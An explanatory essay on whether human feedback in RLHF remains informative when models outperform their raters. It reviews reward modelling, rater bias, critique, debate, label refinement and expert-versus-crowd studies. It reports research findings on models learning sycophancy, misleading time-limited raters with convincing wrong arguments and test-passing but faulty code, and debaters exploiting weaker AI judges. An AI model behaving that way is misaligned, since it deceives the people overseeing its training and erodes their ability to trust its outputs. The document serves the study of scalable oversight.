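# Which Human Judgments Remain Useful Feedback When AI Models Are More Skilled Than Their Raters

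## What does it mean for a human rating to carry information when the model knows more?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models to produce outputs that people rate highly. Raters, whom much of the literature calls annotators or labelers, judge a model's answers, and developers use these judgments to adjust the model. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. According to the RLHF Book, an online textbook, it is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on problems whose answers a program can check.

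RLHF assumes that raters can tell better answers from worse ones. That was a reasonable assumption when models wrote clumsy summaries, but models now outperform many of their raters on much technical work. If a rater cannot follow a proof, their approval is weak evidence that it is valid. The rater may still have information the model lacks, such as what they wanted from the answer. To judge which ratings remain useful, we need to know how a rating enters training, how it can go wrong, and how much information it adds to the model's own assessment.

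### From a choice to a trained model

*Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback in text generation by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, defines human feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns a response, which may be a yes or no, a score, a ranking or a written comment. RLHF mostly relies on choices between two answers, in part because comparing outputs can be faster and more accurate than scoring them. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators judged outputs whose order of quality the researchers had fixed in advance. Their judgments correlated with that order at 0.91 when they compared outputs and at 0.15 when they scored them against expert-written rubrics. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a rubric 4.7.

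The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and first trained a model on example answers that people had written. They then showed a contractor four to nine of the model's answers to one prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, each with a winner and a loser.

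From these pairs the developers train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log P over all the recorded pairs. Only differences between scores matter, since adding ten points to every score would change no prediction. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

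In the last stage, the model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted far from its starting point, to limit how much it could exploit flaws in the scores. No person reads the answers during this stage, so the raters' knowledge can reach the model only through the reward model's scores.

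### What it takes to outskill a rater

A model is more skilled than its raters on a task when its judgments of answers match the gold label more often than theirs do, given the time and tools the raters actually have. The gold label is the judgment that counts as correct when someone scores the ratings. It may come from a proof checker, a later event, or a slower, more careful judgment.

This definition concerns skill at judging, which can differ from skill at writing. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. A diner can tell that the soup is too salty without being able to cook. So a model that writes better code than all of its raters is not necessarily better at judging code, though the gap in writing is a warning that it might be.

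The definition also applies task by task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as more accurate overall than its predecessor but slightly more prone to invent facts, and notes that the quality of its output varies by language. These comparisons are between models and between languages, not between the model and its raters, but they make it unlikely that one general level of skill could determine who judges every answer better. Anthropic still uses crowd workers for what it calls "preference selection".

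### Noise, shared bias and the errors that training selects for

How much does one imperfect rating tell? Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is what it takes to settle a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. For such a question, a rating that is right with probability p, whichever answer is true, carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A rating that is always right carries one bit of information, and one that is right 50% of the time, like a coin toss, carries none. Information drops steeply as accuracy falls. A rating that is right 75% of the time carries about 0.19 bits, and one that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.03. It would take at least seven ratings at 60% accuracy to supply as much information as one at 75%.

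Weak ratings can still add up if their errors are noise, meaning that they differ from rater to rater and so shrink when averaged. If 25 raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 85% of the time. This reasoning underlies Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result that a large enough group of independent voters, each somewhat better than chance, will almost always reach the right verdict by majority.

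Now suppose the raters share a misconception about the question, so that each is right only 40% of the time. The majority of 25 is then right about 15% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that figure further. This kind of error, which raters have in common and averaging does not remove, is called shared bias. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a 60–40 split into a lead of about 0.4 points for the preferred answer, whether or not that answer is correct. More data makes the estimate of that lead more precise in either case.

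A majority vote that is wrong 85% of the time carries as many bits of information as one that is right 85% of the time, because anyone who knew about the raters' misconception could reverse the verdict. But bits measure what an ideal reader could extract, whereas a reward model is trained on the votes as given, and the developer seldom knows which questions the raters get wrong.

Agreement among raters does not show whether they are usually right, either. Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every comparison had one correct answer and the raters erred independently and equally often, they would agree at that rate whether each was right about 84% of the time or about 16% of the time.

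A well-studied example of shared bias is sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes even when it is false. If raters favor answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a related process in which changes in the raters' state bias their choices and the reward model learns that bias.

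*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes what optimization does to such a tilt. In an idealized version of the final training stage, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β stands for how hard the developers optimize. The paper proves that a behavior then becomes more common exactly when the starting model's answers that show it have a higher average value of e^(β × score) than those that don't.

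Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a flaw that raters mistake for a virtue, that raters give answers with the flaw one extra point, and that the answers are otherwise equal. At β = 5 the flaw appears in about 13% of answers, and at β = 10 in about 96%. Someone who had checked the raters on a sample of the original answers would have seen the flaw about once per 1,000 answers and concluded that the raters were excellent judges.

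Training selects for errors of this sort, and a rater's average accuracy is a poor guide to them. Noise mostly slows learning, but optimization pushes the model toward answers that earn reward through a blind spot. The blind spot may be rare, or may involve answers so unusual that no rater saw one during data collection. Shapira and colleagues note that sycophancy often increases after training on preferences. Their formula also implies that training cannot amplify a flaw the starting model never produces.

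### Added information

So far the measure has been what a rating tells about the truth to someone who knows nothing else. A developer whose model outskills its raters is not in that position, because the model already has an opinion. Let Y be the target, such as whether an answer is correct. Let H be the human rating and M the model's own prediction of Y. The quantity that matters is then

I(H;Y|M) = I(H,M;Y) − I(M;Y).

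The first term on the right is the information that the rating and the prediction jointly carry about the target, and the second is the information that the prediction carries alone. The difference is the information about the target that the rating adds to what the model could already predict. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) gives the same identity for two signals inside a reward model and proves that the gain is zero only if the new signal and the target are independent given the old signal. The gain can therefore be positive even when the two signals overlap heavily.

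A rating's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how much information it adds. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) separates a model's accuracy from its redundancy with the models already chosen for a team. A human rater is in the same position as a candidate for that team.

An accurate rating can add nothing to what the model already knows. Suppose a rater checks an answer using only the text on the screen and is right 75% of the time. The model has read the same text, extracted everything relevant from it, and put the chance that the answer is correct at 90%. The rater's slips come from tiredness or luck, and the rating has no connection with the truth beyond what the text contains. The right estimate is therefore 90% whatever the rater says. A developer who treated the rating as new evidence would multiply the model's odds of nine to one by the rater's three to one and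 wrongly arrive at 96%, or divide them if the rater disagreed and wrongly arrive at 75%. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) proves that when a human's prediction has no connection with the label beyond what the input contains, the correct estimate does not depend on it. The proof also shows that the usual formula for combining the two predictions goes wrong in this case because the human's prediction is informative on its own.

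That argument holds only if M is the model's full probability. If M is just a yes or no, a rating may appear to add information merely because people tend to be right on easy questions, and the developer could have gotten that information from the model's own confidence.

A poor rating can still add information if the rater's errors are unrelated to the model's. If the model is right 90% of the time and the rater 60%, the rating adds about 0.01 bits to the model's answer, roughly a third of what it carries alone. One such rating is too weak to justify overruling the model, but if 25 such raters vote 16 to 9 against the model's answer, that answer is probably wrong. Unrelated errors are a real possibility, at least in simple perception. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) tested whether human and model labels of images were related,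 given the true label. It found almost no relation in one collection and a weak one in another, mainly where the images were so degraded that both did badly. This is much less certain to hold for long technical answers, where a person and a model may fall for the same plausible mistake.

A rating can carry information without being useful, as with the single rater who adds 0.01 bits and changes no decision. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) define a signal's value as the loss it lets an ideal decision-maker avoid. For a yes/no question, this value equals the signal's information in bits (up to the choice of unit) when the penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability the decision-maker gave to the truth. Under other penalties, an informative signal can have zero value. They write about AI advice to a human, but the definition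 works equally well with the roles exchanged. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) explicitly exchange the roles and propose measuring what human decisions add to AI predictions. This requires cases with a record of the rating, the prediction and the truth.

People add the most information when they have evidence the model lacks. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected users' complaints and corrections from real chatbot conversations. They then had two models revise the criticized answers, once with the user's remark and once without it. The stronger model resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the remark and 70% without it. The weaker model resolved it in 53% with the remark and 26% without it.

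These figures probably overstate how much the feedback helped. Only one of the two revisions was made with the remark, yet both were judged on whether they addressed it. The judge was an AI (a language model in place of a human rater), and on real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check. Still, the gap is large. Another result bears on whether AI judges can replace people here. When only the revision made with the remark had resolved the issue, an AI judge comparing the stronger model's two revisions preferred that revision just 34% of the time.

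### Judgments that track facts and judgments that carry authority

All of this assumes that the rating is about some target Y. Sometimes the target doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, such as whether a proof is valid or a dose of medicine is safe. A rating of such a target is a fact-tracking judgment. Other ratings, called authority judgments, help determine their own target. If a person asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, the remark partly determines what a good answer is.

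The distinction draws on *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), which considers why developers should defer to raters at all. Raters may be applying the developers' own views to cases the developers have no time to judge, in which case the developers can freely overrule them. They may instead be providing evidence, or they may have authority, so that their choice counts because of who they are. Coyne reserves authority for a representative group to whom the developers have in effect handed the decision, and doubts that a lone rater could have it. Authority judgment is broader here because it includes one person's say over what they themselves want.

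Correctness is the clearest case of fact-tracking. The other kinds of rating fall in different places:

- **Preferences:** the vegan pasta is an example, and here authority dominates.
- **Values:** whether parents may read a teenager's messages is a question on which people claim a say, though facts about the likely harm bear on it too.
- **Taste:** when someone picks the better of two verses for a birthday card, the choice settles which one that person likes. It is only evidence about which one the recipient will enjoy.
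- **Plausibility:** a baker who reads a recipe and predicts that the cake will not rise is tracking a fact, one that the oven will settle.
- **Consequences:** a tenant can report whether a letter that a chatbot drafted got the deposit back, which is a fact, and also whether the result was worth the quarrel, which is for the tenant to decide.

The wording of a question can change whether a rating expresses the rater's own view or estimates a fact. Raters answering "Does this offend you?" report their own reactions, while those answering "Would most people find this offensive?" predict other people's, which a model might well do better. The wording also changes what disagreement means. A split vote is a sign of error when raters are judging the same fact, but it may accurately reflect a divided public when they are stating what they want. Coyne therefore argues that developers should not use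 agreement between raters to check ratings that express what people want.

Authority judgments can lose their information value like any other judgment, because a model that has learned enough about a person could predict the vegan request before it came. The better the prediction M, the less information H adds, whatever kind of judgment H is. But when a rating matters because of the rater's standing, it can still matter after it stops adding information, just as correctly predicting someone's vote doesn't replace their casting it. How far this consideration reaches is a moral question that measuring information can't settle.

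Most real ratings mix authority judgments with fact-tracking judgments. Suppose that a rater compares two answers about a painkiller, one kinder in tone and the other more accurate about the dose, and picks the kinder. That choice combines an authority judgment about tone with perhaps a failed fact-tracking judgment about the dose, and the reward model receives both as a single win. Coyne proposes splitting the rating into separate dimensions, each with its own raters and its own way of checking them. Somebody must then decide how much weight to give tone relative to accuracy, and Coyne grants that this decision raises the same question of whose judgment it is and on what grounds.

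## Can raters still tell whether an answer is correct?

Whether an answer gives the right dose of a painkiller does not depend on what the rater prefers, so researchers can test ratings of correctness directly by comparing them with gold labels. People who have only a few minutes per answer make many mistakes. It is less clear whether training the model makes these mistakes more common, or whether help from other models makes them rarer.

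### Approval before and after training

The best-known experiment used models far weaker than today's. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model more correct or only more convincing. They distinguished three things that people tend to call "reward": whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time says it is, and the automatic score that training maximizes in place of that person's judgment. Training raises the automatic score, and they measured how the other two changed.

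The first task was reading comprehension. Each question had two possible answers and concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words). The model had to pick an answer and argue for it. The raters were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide whether the model's answer was correct. The answers treated as correct came from people with no time limit. In the second task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct if it passed every official test, with an average of 34 tests per program. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

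Wen and colleagues trained models in three settings, each with its own automatic reward. Two settings used a reading task. The reward model in one was trained on people's verdicts on this kind of question, and the reward model in the other was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. In the third setting, programming, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest official tests, because raters in a pilot study had each relied on two or three simple tests.

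| Setting | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Approval of wrong answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any setting. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise.

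After training, a rater's approval is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are correct and raters approve 75% of those, both before and after training. At the first setting's rates, raters approve about 38 correct answers and 21 wrong ones before training, so an approved answer has a 65% chance of being correct. After training, they approve the same number of correct answers but about 33 wrong ones, which lowers the chance to 54%. The information a verdict gives about correctness drops from about 0.09 bits to less than 0.01.

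The 75% is generous. If half the answers are correct and raters approve 65.1% of the wrong ones, an overall error rate of 58.5% means they approve only about 48% of the correct ones. Approval would then be a mild sign that the answer was wrong. The estimate is rough because the 65.1% comes from a subset of the questions.

The raters were still careful. They used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones. But the trained model's wrong arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so raters relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, compared with 58.3% for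 the program from before training. Error rates rose for 71% of raters in the first setting, 76% in the second and 90% in the third. That looks much more like shared bias than noise, so a majority vote would probably not have removed it. Wen and colleagues did not vary the raters' skill, so we can't tell from their study whether specialists would have done better.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the study's code and found that the reading task was close to impossible for the model. During training, the code cut each story off after 482 tokens. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86–88% of them as insufficient. The reward model had no access to the story, so an argument could earn a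 high score only by sounding right. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

When they repeated the general-reward setting with a newer model, the full story and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but without the full story, accuracy barely exceeded chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The problem was milder in the programming task, where roughly a third of the prompts were cut short.

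Wen's team replies in a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, on the forum LessWrong. They say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source.

The critique does not invalidate the finding that people who had the full story and three minutes approved more of the trained model's wrong answers, but it does undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such a model by default. Neither version of the experiment recreates the situation of a model more skilled than its raters, which has the evidence and can use it when they cannot. In the original, both the model and the reward model lacked the evidence, and in the corrected version both had it.

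### What a confident tone hides

Older evidence, independent of any training run, indicates that style sways raters' verdicts about facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and unsure in others. Crowd raters marked the factual errors, and the researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

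The crowd raters missed factual errors, and they missed more of them when the answer sounded confident. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, and they knew what they were looking for. Still, the raters' bias in favor of assertive answers is the kind of error that a reward model learns and optimization then amplifies. Overall quality scores from a separate group of raters had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive an answer sounded.

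Another test by Hosking and colleagues bears on Coyne's proposal to split ratings into separate dimensions. They sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different question. This made the answer irrelevant but no less accurate, and the instructions told raters to judge factual accuracy in absolute terms. Raters still reported more factual errors in these answers. They seem to have formed an overall impression first and let it influence their other ratings, so asking about accuracy separately may not be enough to get an independent judgment of it.

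### Critiques written by another model

If raters miss errors because finding them takes too long, another model could find them instead. Confirming that a step in an argument is wrong should take less skill than noticing the error unprompted.

Models are getting good at finding errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in psychology papers, ten per paper. The models caught the first batch almost immediately, and making harder errors required deleting necessary information as well as inserting mistakes. Different models caught different errors, so a rater with critiques from several models would see more of the flaws than a rater with only one. However, the test did not count false alarms, which a rater would have to separate from the real flaws.

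*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper by Gary King and Steven Worthington that compared AI critiques with those of well-paid experts. The study used 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts from a service that pays outside specialists to review Harvard faculty's papers before journal submission. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts. Its reviews outscored the human ones by wide margins and contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

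Another AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did most of the judging. It compared all 134 pairs, while three former journal editors each compared the same ten, for a total of 30 human judgments. The editors also preferred the AI's review in most cases. For its overall ranking, GPT-5.5 saw the two reviews without the manuscript, so it could reward a review for seeming thorough but could not check its claims against the paper. In a later check with the manuscript, it still preferred the AI's review in at least 132 pairs. Two other comparisons from 2026 had conflicting results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*, but two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria. Even if AI reviews are better, a preference for them doesn't show that they help people catch errors.

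*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether help makes raters more accurate. In its first study, 192 people answered two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. On their own, they were right 55% of the time. They then questioned a language model, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and their accuracy rose to 71%. The model was right on 75% of these questions when asked directly, so the participants would have done better by always accepting its answer.

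In the second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They all saw GPT-4's answers, which were again correct 75% of the time. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to check to find out whether each answer was right. Specialists had confirmed that for each wrong answer, at least one point would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. People with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing research, even when the answers were wrong.

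Raters who score below the model can still add information. In the first study, people moved toward the model's answer about half as far, in log-odds, when it was wrong as when it was right. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model had been wrong when asked directly. In 40 of them, the person had gotten the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer by questioning it in different ways. In another 20, the model had given the right answer this time. The people in those 40 conversations did add information, but catching contradictions will stop working if models stop contradicting themselves.

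Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment with more hopeful results, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On the experiment's factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Part of the advantage of working with the model probably came from people giving their own answer when they already knew it and deferring to the model otherwise. This part of the advantage shrinks as models become able to answer more of the questions that people can.

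An expert's objection can still be good evidence that an AI's answer is wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in some of an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and had experts check the assessments. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. An objection therefore multiplied the odds of an error by 4.4, while the lack of one only reduced the odds to about 0.6 times their earlier value. But the experts often did not act on what they noticed. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and in 17% where it was right.

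Giving several raters the same critique can also bias them in the same direction, so their errors no longer average out. In a small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper on the basis of the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower spread is what one would expect if the critique anchored everyone who read it, though one paper and four people are weak evidence.

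### Debate between models

A critique gives the rater only one side. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a false claim will be harder to defend against an equally capable opponent.

The largest recent test with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), gave this hope some support. It included five experiments with 507 participants. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). In each experiment, about half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, at no more than 100 words a turn.

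Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. In a comparison group, judges could question a single copy of the model, which argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Pooling the debate judges' verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but letting the judges discuss the debate did not help. Of all the judges who had read a debate, 61.3% were right, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident.

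An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, and a single adviser lowered it by 1.3.

Even with these gains, an individual judge who had read a debate did only a little better than chance, which was 50% on Carro and colleagues' questions. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, was right 85% of the time before reading any debate. Reading one lowered its accuracy to 79%, while GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Debate corrected some of the participants' misconceptions, but Claude Sonnet 4 would have given a developer far more accurate judgments than any one participant. The participants' verdicts could still add information if their mistakes differed from the model's, but accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether they did.

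The single adviser is also a weak baseline for debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that an adviser assigned a position may be arguing for an answer it would never have given. A fairer comparison lets the adviser choose its own side. The first study by Recchia and colleagues came close to this, since people questioned a model that was free to give its own view. Some first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-turn debate. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but the difference was not significant in the planned test. Both groups scored below the model's 75%. The arguments did help on the questions the model got wrong, where an independent check is worth having.

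Debate has worked best in experiments where the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, because they can quote evidence the judge hasn't seen. When the judge has the same material but reasons less well, the gains have been smaller and less consistent. A rater checking a long proof is closer to the second case. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, nobody had trained the debaters to win. They cite other work from 2026 in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

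### Using weak choices to repair the training examples

Critique and debate are meant to improve the rater's verdict. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, accept that the verdict is poor and change how developers use it. Their method, iterative label refinement, uses raters' choices to correct the human-written example answers that the model first learned from, rather than to adjust the model directly. The model drafts a replacement, and the rater chooses between it and the original.

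In each round, the developers split the examples into two halves and train one model on each. Each model then answers the questions in the half it has not seen, because on familiar questions it would tend to repeat the mistakes it had learned. A rater compares each new answer with the old one, and the new answer replaces the old one if the rater judges it better. Most of the experiments limited replacements to 15% of the examples per round. The developers later train a fresh model on the corrected set.

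Suppose that in 100 cases the old answer is wrong and the new one is right, and that in another 100 the reverse is true. Raters who choose correctly 60% of the time will fix 60 examples and spoil 40, for a net gain of 20. At 40% accuracy, there would be a net loss of 20. The method can therefore use weak judgments, but not ones that a shared misconception has made worse than chance.

Ye and colleagues compared label refinement with direct preference optimization, a common form of RLHF that trains on raters' choices between answers without a separate reward model. In most of their experiments, a small language model replaced the unreliable people. It wrote the examples and chose between answers to train a larger model. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. Direct preference optimization gave little or no improvement over training on the flawed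 examples alone, and sometimes made the model worse. Label refinement did better in all four combinations of task and model size.

Ye and colleagues trace the difference to the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. When raters' choices are unreliable, a weak penalty lets the model exploit their errors. A strong penalty prevents that but also stops the model from unlearning mistakes it picked up from the examples. Label refinement avoids this problem because each new model is trained afresh on better examples. The raters' choices still helped, despite being unreliable. Performance got worse when the researchers replaced the same share of examples with model-written answers without consulting a rater.

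They also ran a version with rushed workers, who had one or two minutes to write each example answer and 30 seconds to a minute to choose between two answers. One worker explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and a rater replaced this with the model's correct definition. With GPT-4o as the judge, label refinement kept improving the model over two rounds, while direct preference optimization leveled off. But the results looked most like the simulations with poor examples and reliable choices, so comparing answers was apparently easy even at speed. The human study is therefore good evidence that people can recognize an answer better than one they would have written themselves, but weaker evidence about people who cannot tell which answer is right.

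### When a program checks the proof

In some fields, raters no longer have to judge correctness. Mathematical proofs written in the Lean language, for example, are detailed enough that a computer can check every step. This matters most when a proof is too long for any rater to read, because an expert's impression that it looks sound is then very weak evidence.

Lean establishes that a proof proves the formal statement at its head. It cannot establish that this statement says what its author meant. People have to check that, and it is easy to get wrong. Take the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It concerns the zeta function, which for some complex numbers s is the endless sum

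1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to other values of s, where the sum does not settle on any number. Apart from a known series of exceptions at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the hypothesis says, every s at which the function equals zero has real part ½.

Suppose someone writing the formal statement forgets the extension. The statement would then be that s has real part ½ wherever the sum converges and equals zero. But the sum converges only where the real part of s is greater than 1, and it never equals zero there, so the statement is true only because it applies to no values of s. Lean would accept a short, correct proof of it, but the proof would have no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis.

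Whoever checks the statement must therefore read it together with the definitions it relies on, and confirm that the proof assumes only the standard axioms, which is easy because Lean can list the axioms a proof uses. The check is a small job compared with reading 17 million lines, but it takes someone who understands both the mathematics and how Lean expresses it. It is still a fact-tracking judgment, because mathematicians had agreed on what the hypothesis says long before anyone proved it. Whether a theorem is worth proving is a separate matter of taste, which checking doesn't settle.

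Software can also pass a check without meeting its purpose, and often there is no settled statement of what it should do. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the gold label came from a set of tests, and someone had to decide that passing them meant a program was correct. Many people could make that decision for a well-known exercise. But if a shop orders a program to calculate refunds, a proof checker can confirm that the program follows the written rules in every case, while only the shop can say whether a customer who returns half of a two-for-one offer should get any money back.

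## Do more raters, or expert raters, restore the signal?

Proof checkers can't verify most answers. A developer who distrusts the ratings of those answers can collect more ratings or hire raters who know the subject. More raters reduce noise but leave shared bias in place. Experts may remove a shared bias if it comes from not knowing the subject. Several studies have shown the same material to experts and to crowds, and the experts' measured advantage depends a good deal on who supplied the labels treated as correct.

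### Two groups of raters, one ranking

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalyzed MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd raters and two expert raters had judged each comparison on a five-point scale. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons, so half had no expert verdict without a rule for resolving their disagreements. Depending on the rule, experts and crowd named opposite winners in 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd raters. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, including cases where only one group saw a tie, and named opposite winners on 9.2%.

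There was no gold label to show which group was right, so 9.2% can't be read as the crowd's error rate. Nor does it show that the groups differ in skill or outlook, because noise alone could produce about as many reversals as Jha found. Suppose there are no ties and all four raters independently pick the better answer 80% of the time. The chance that both pairs agree internally is then (0.64 + 0.04)², or 0.46. The chance that they do so on opposite answers is 2 × 0.64 × 0.04, or 0.05, which is 11% of the first figure. A second collection, MT-Bench, is consistent with this explanation. Its two groups were the benchmark's own authors and recruited experts, with no crowd involved, and they still named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons.

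Jha then ranked the six models by how often each one won, and the order was the same whether the labels came from experts or from the crowd. Win rates can match even when the two groups disagree on many individual comparisons. Suppose they disagree on 20 of 100 comparisons between models A and B, with the experts favoring A in ten and the crowd favoring A in the other ten. A's win rate is then the same under both sets of labels.

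The rankings were also identical partly by luck. Switching from expert to crowd raters typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and most adjacent models happened to be further apart than that. Jha estimates that the switch would displace at least one model in 28% of six-model rankings like this one, 86% of ten-model rankings and nearly all twenty-model rankings.

A reward model learns from each comparison separately, so where the groups disagree, what it learns depends on which group the developer hired. Jha expects reward models to learn the conflicting preferences for this reason, but did not train any. The harm would be small if the conflicting judgments were noise, and larger if they depended on some feature of the answers, such as a confident tone. The win rates could look the same in both cases.

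Jha also had three AI judges, all small enough to run on one workstation, assess a sample of the comparisons. They agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. These figures exclude comparisons on which a judge changed its verdict when Jha swapped the order of the two answers, which happened between 24% and 45% of the time. With those included, the gap shrinks to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges it could be due to chance. The judges may have learned from crowd ratings, which could explain the gap, but Jha could not test this. Whatever the reason, an AI judge's reported rate of agreement with people depends partly on which people the developer asked.

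### What professional translators notice

Translation is a firmer test of expertise, because a professional can point to the word that is wrong. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), crowd raters and professional translators scored translations from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation's annual contest (WMT) on the same scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, there were two human translations and eight machine translations. The professionals ranked the human ones first and second, with averages of 4.34 and 4.29, against 4.03 for the best machine. The crowd ranked them second and seventh. All ten of the crowd's averages were between 4.83 and 5.11, so their exact order is partly due to chance, but the crowd clearly missed a gap that the professionals saw.

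The contest's own raters had ranked the only human translation they covered last of nine. They compared each translation with an English reference version rather than with the Chinese original, so the method as well as the raters may explain the result.

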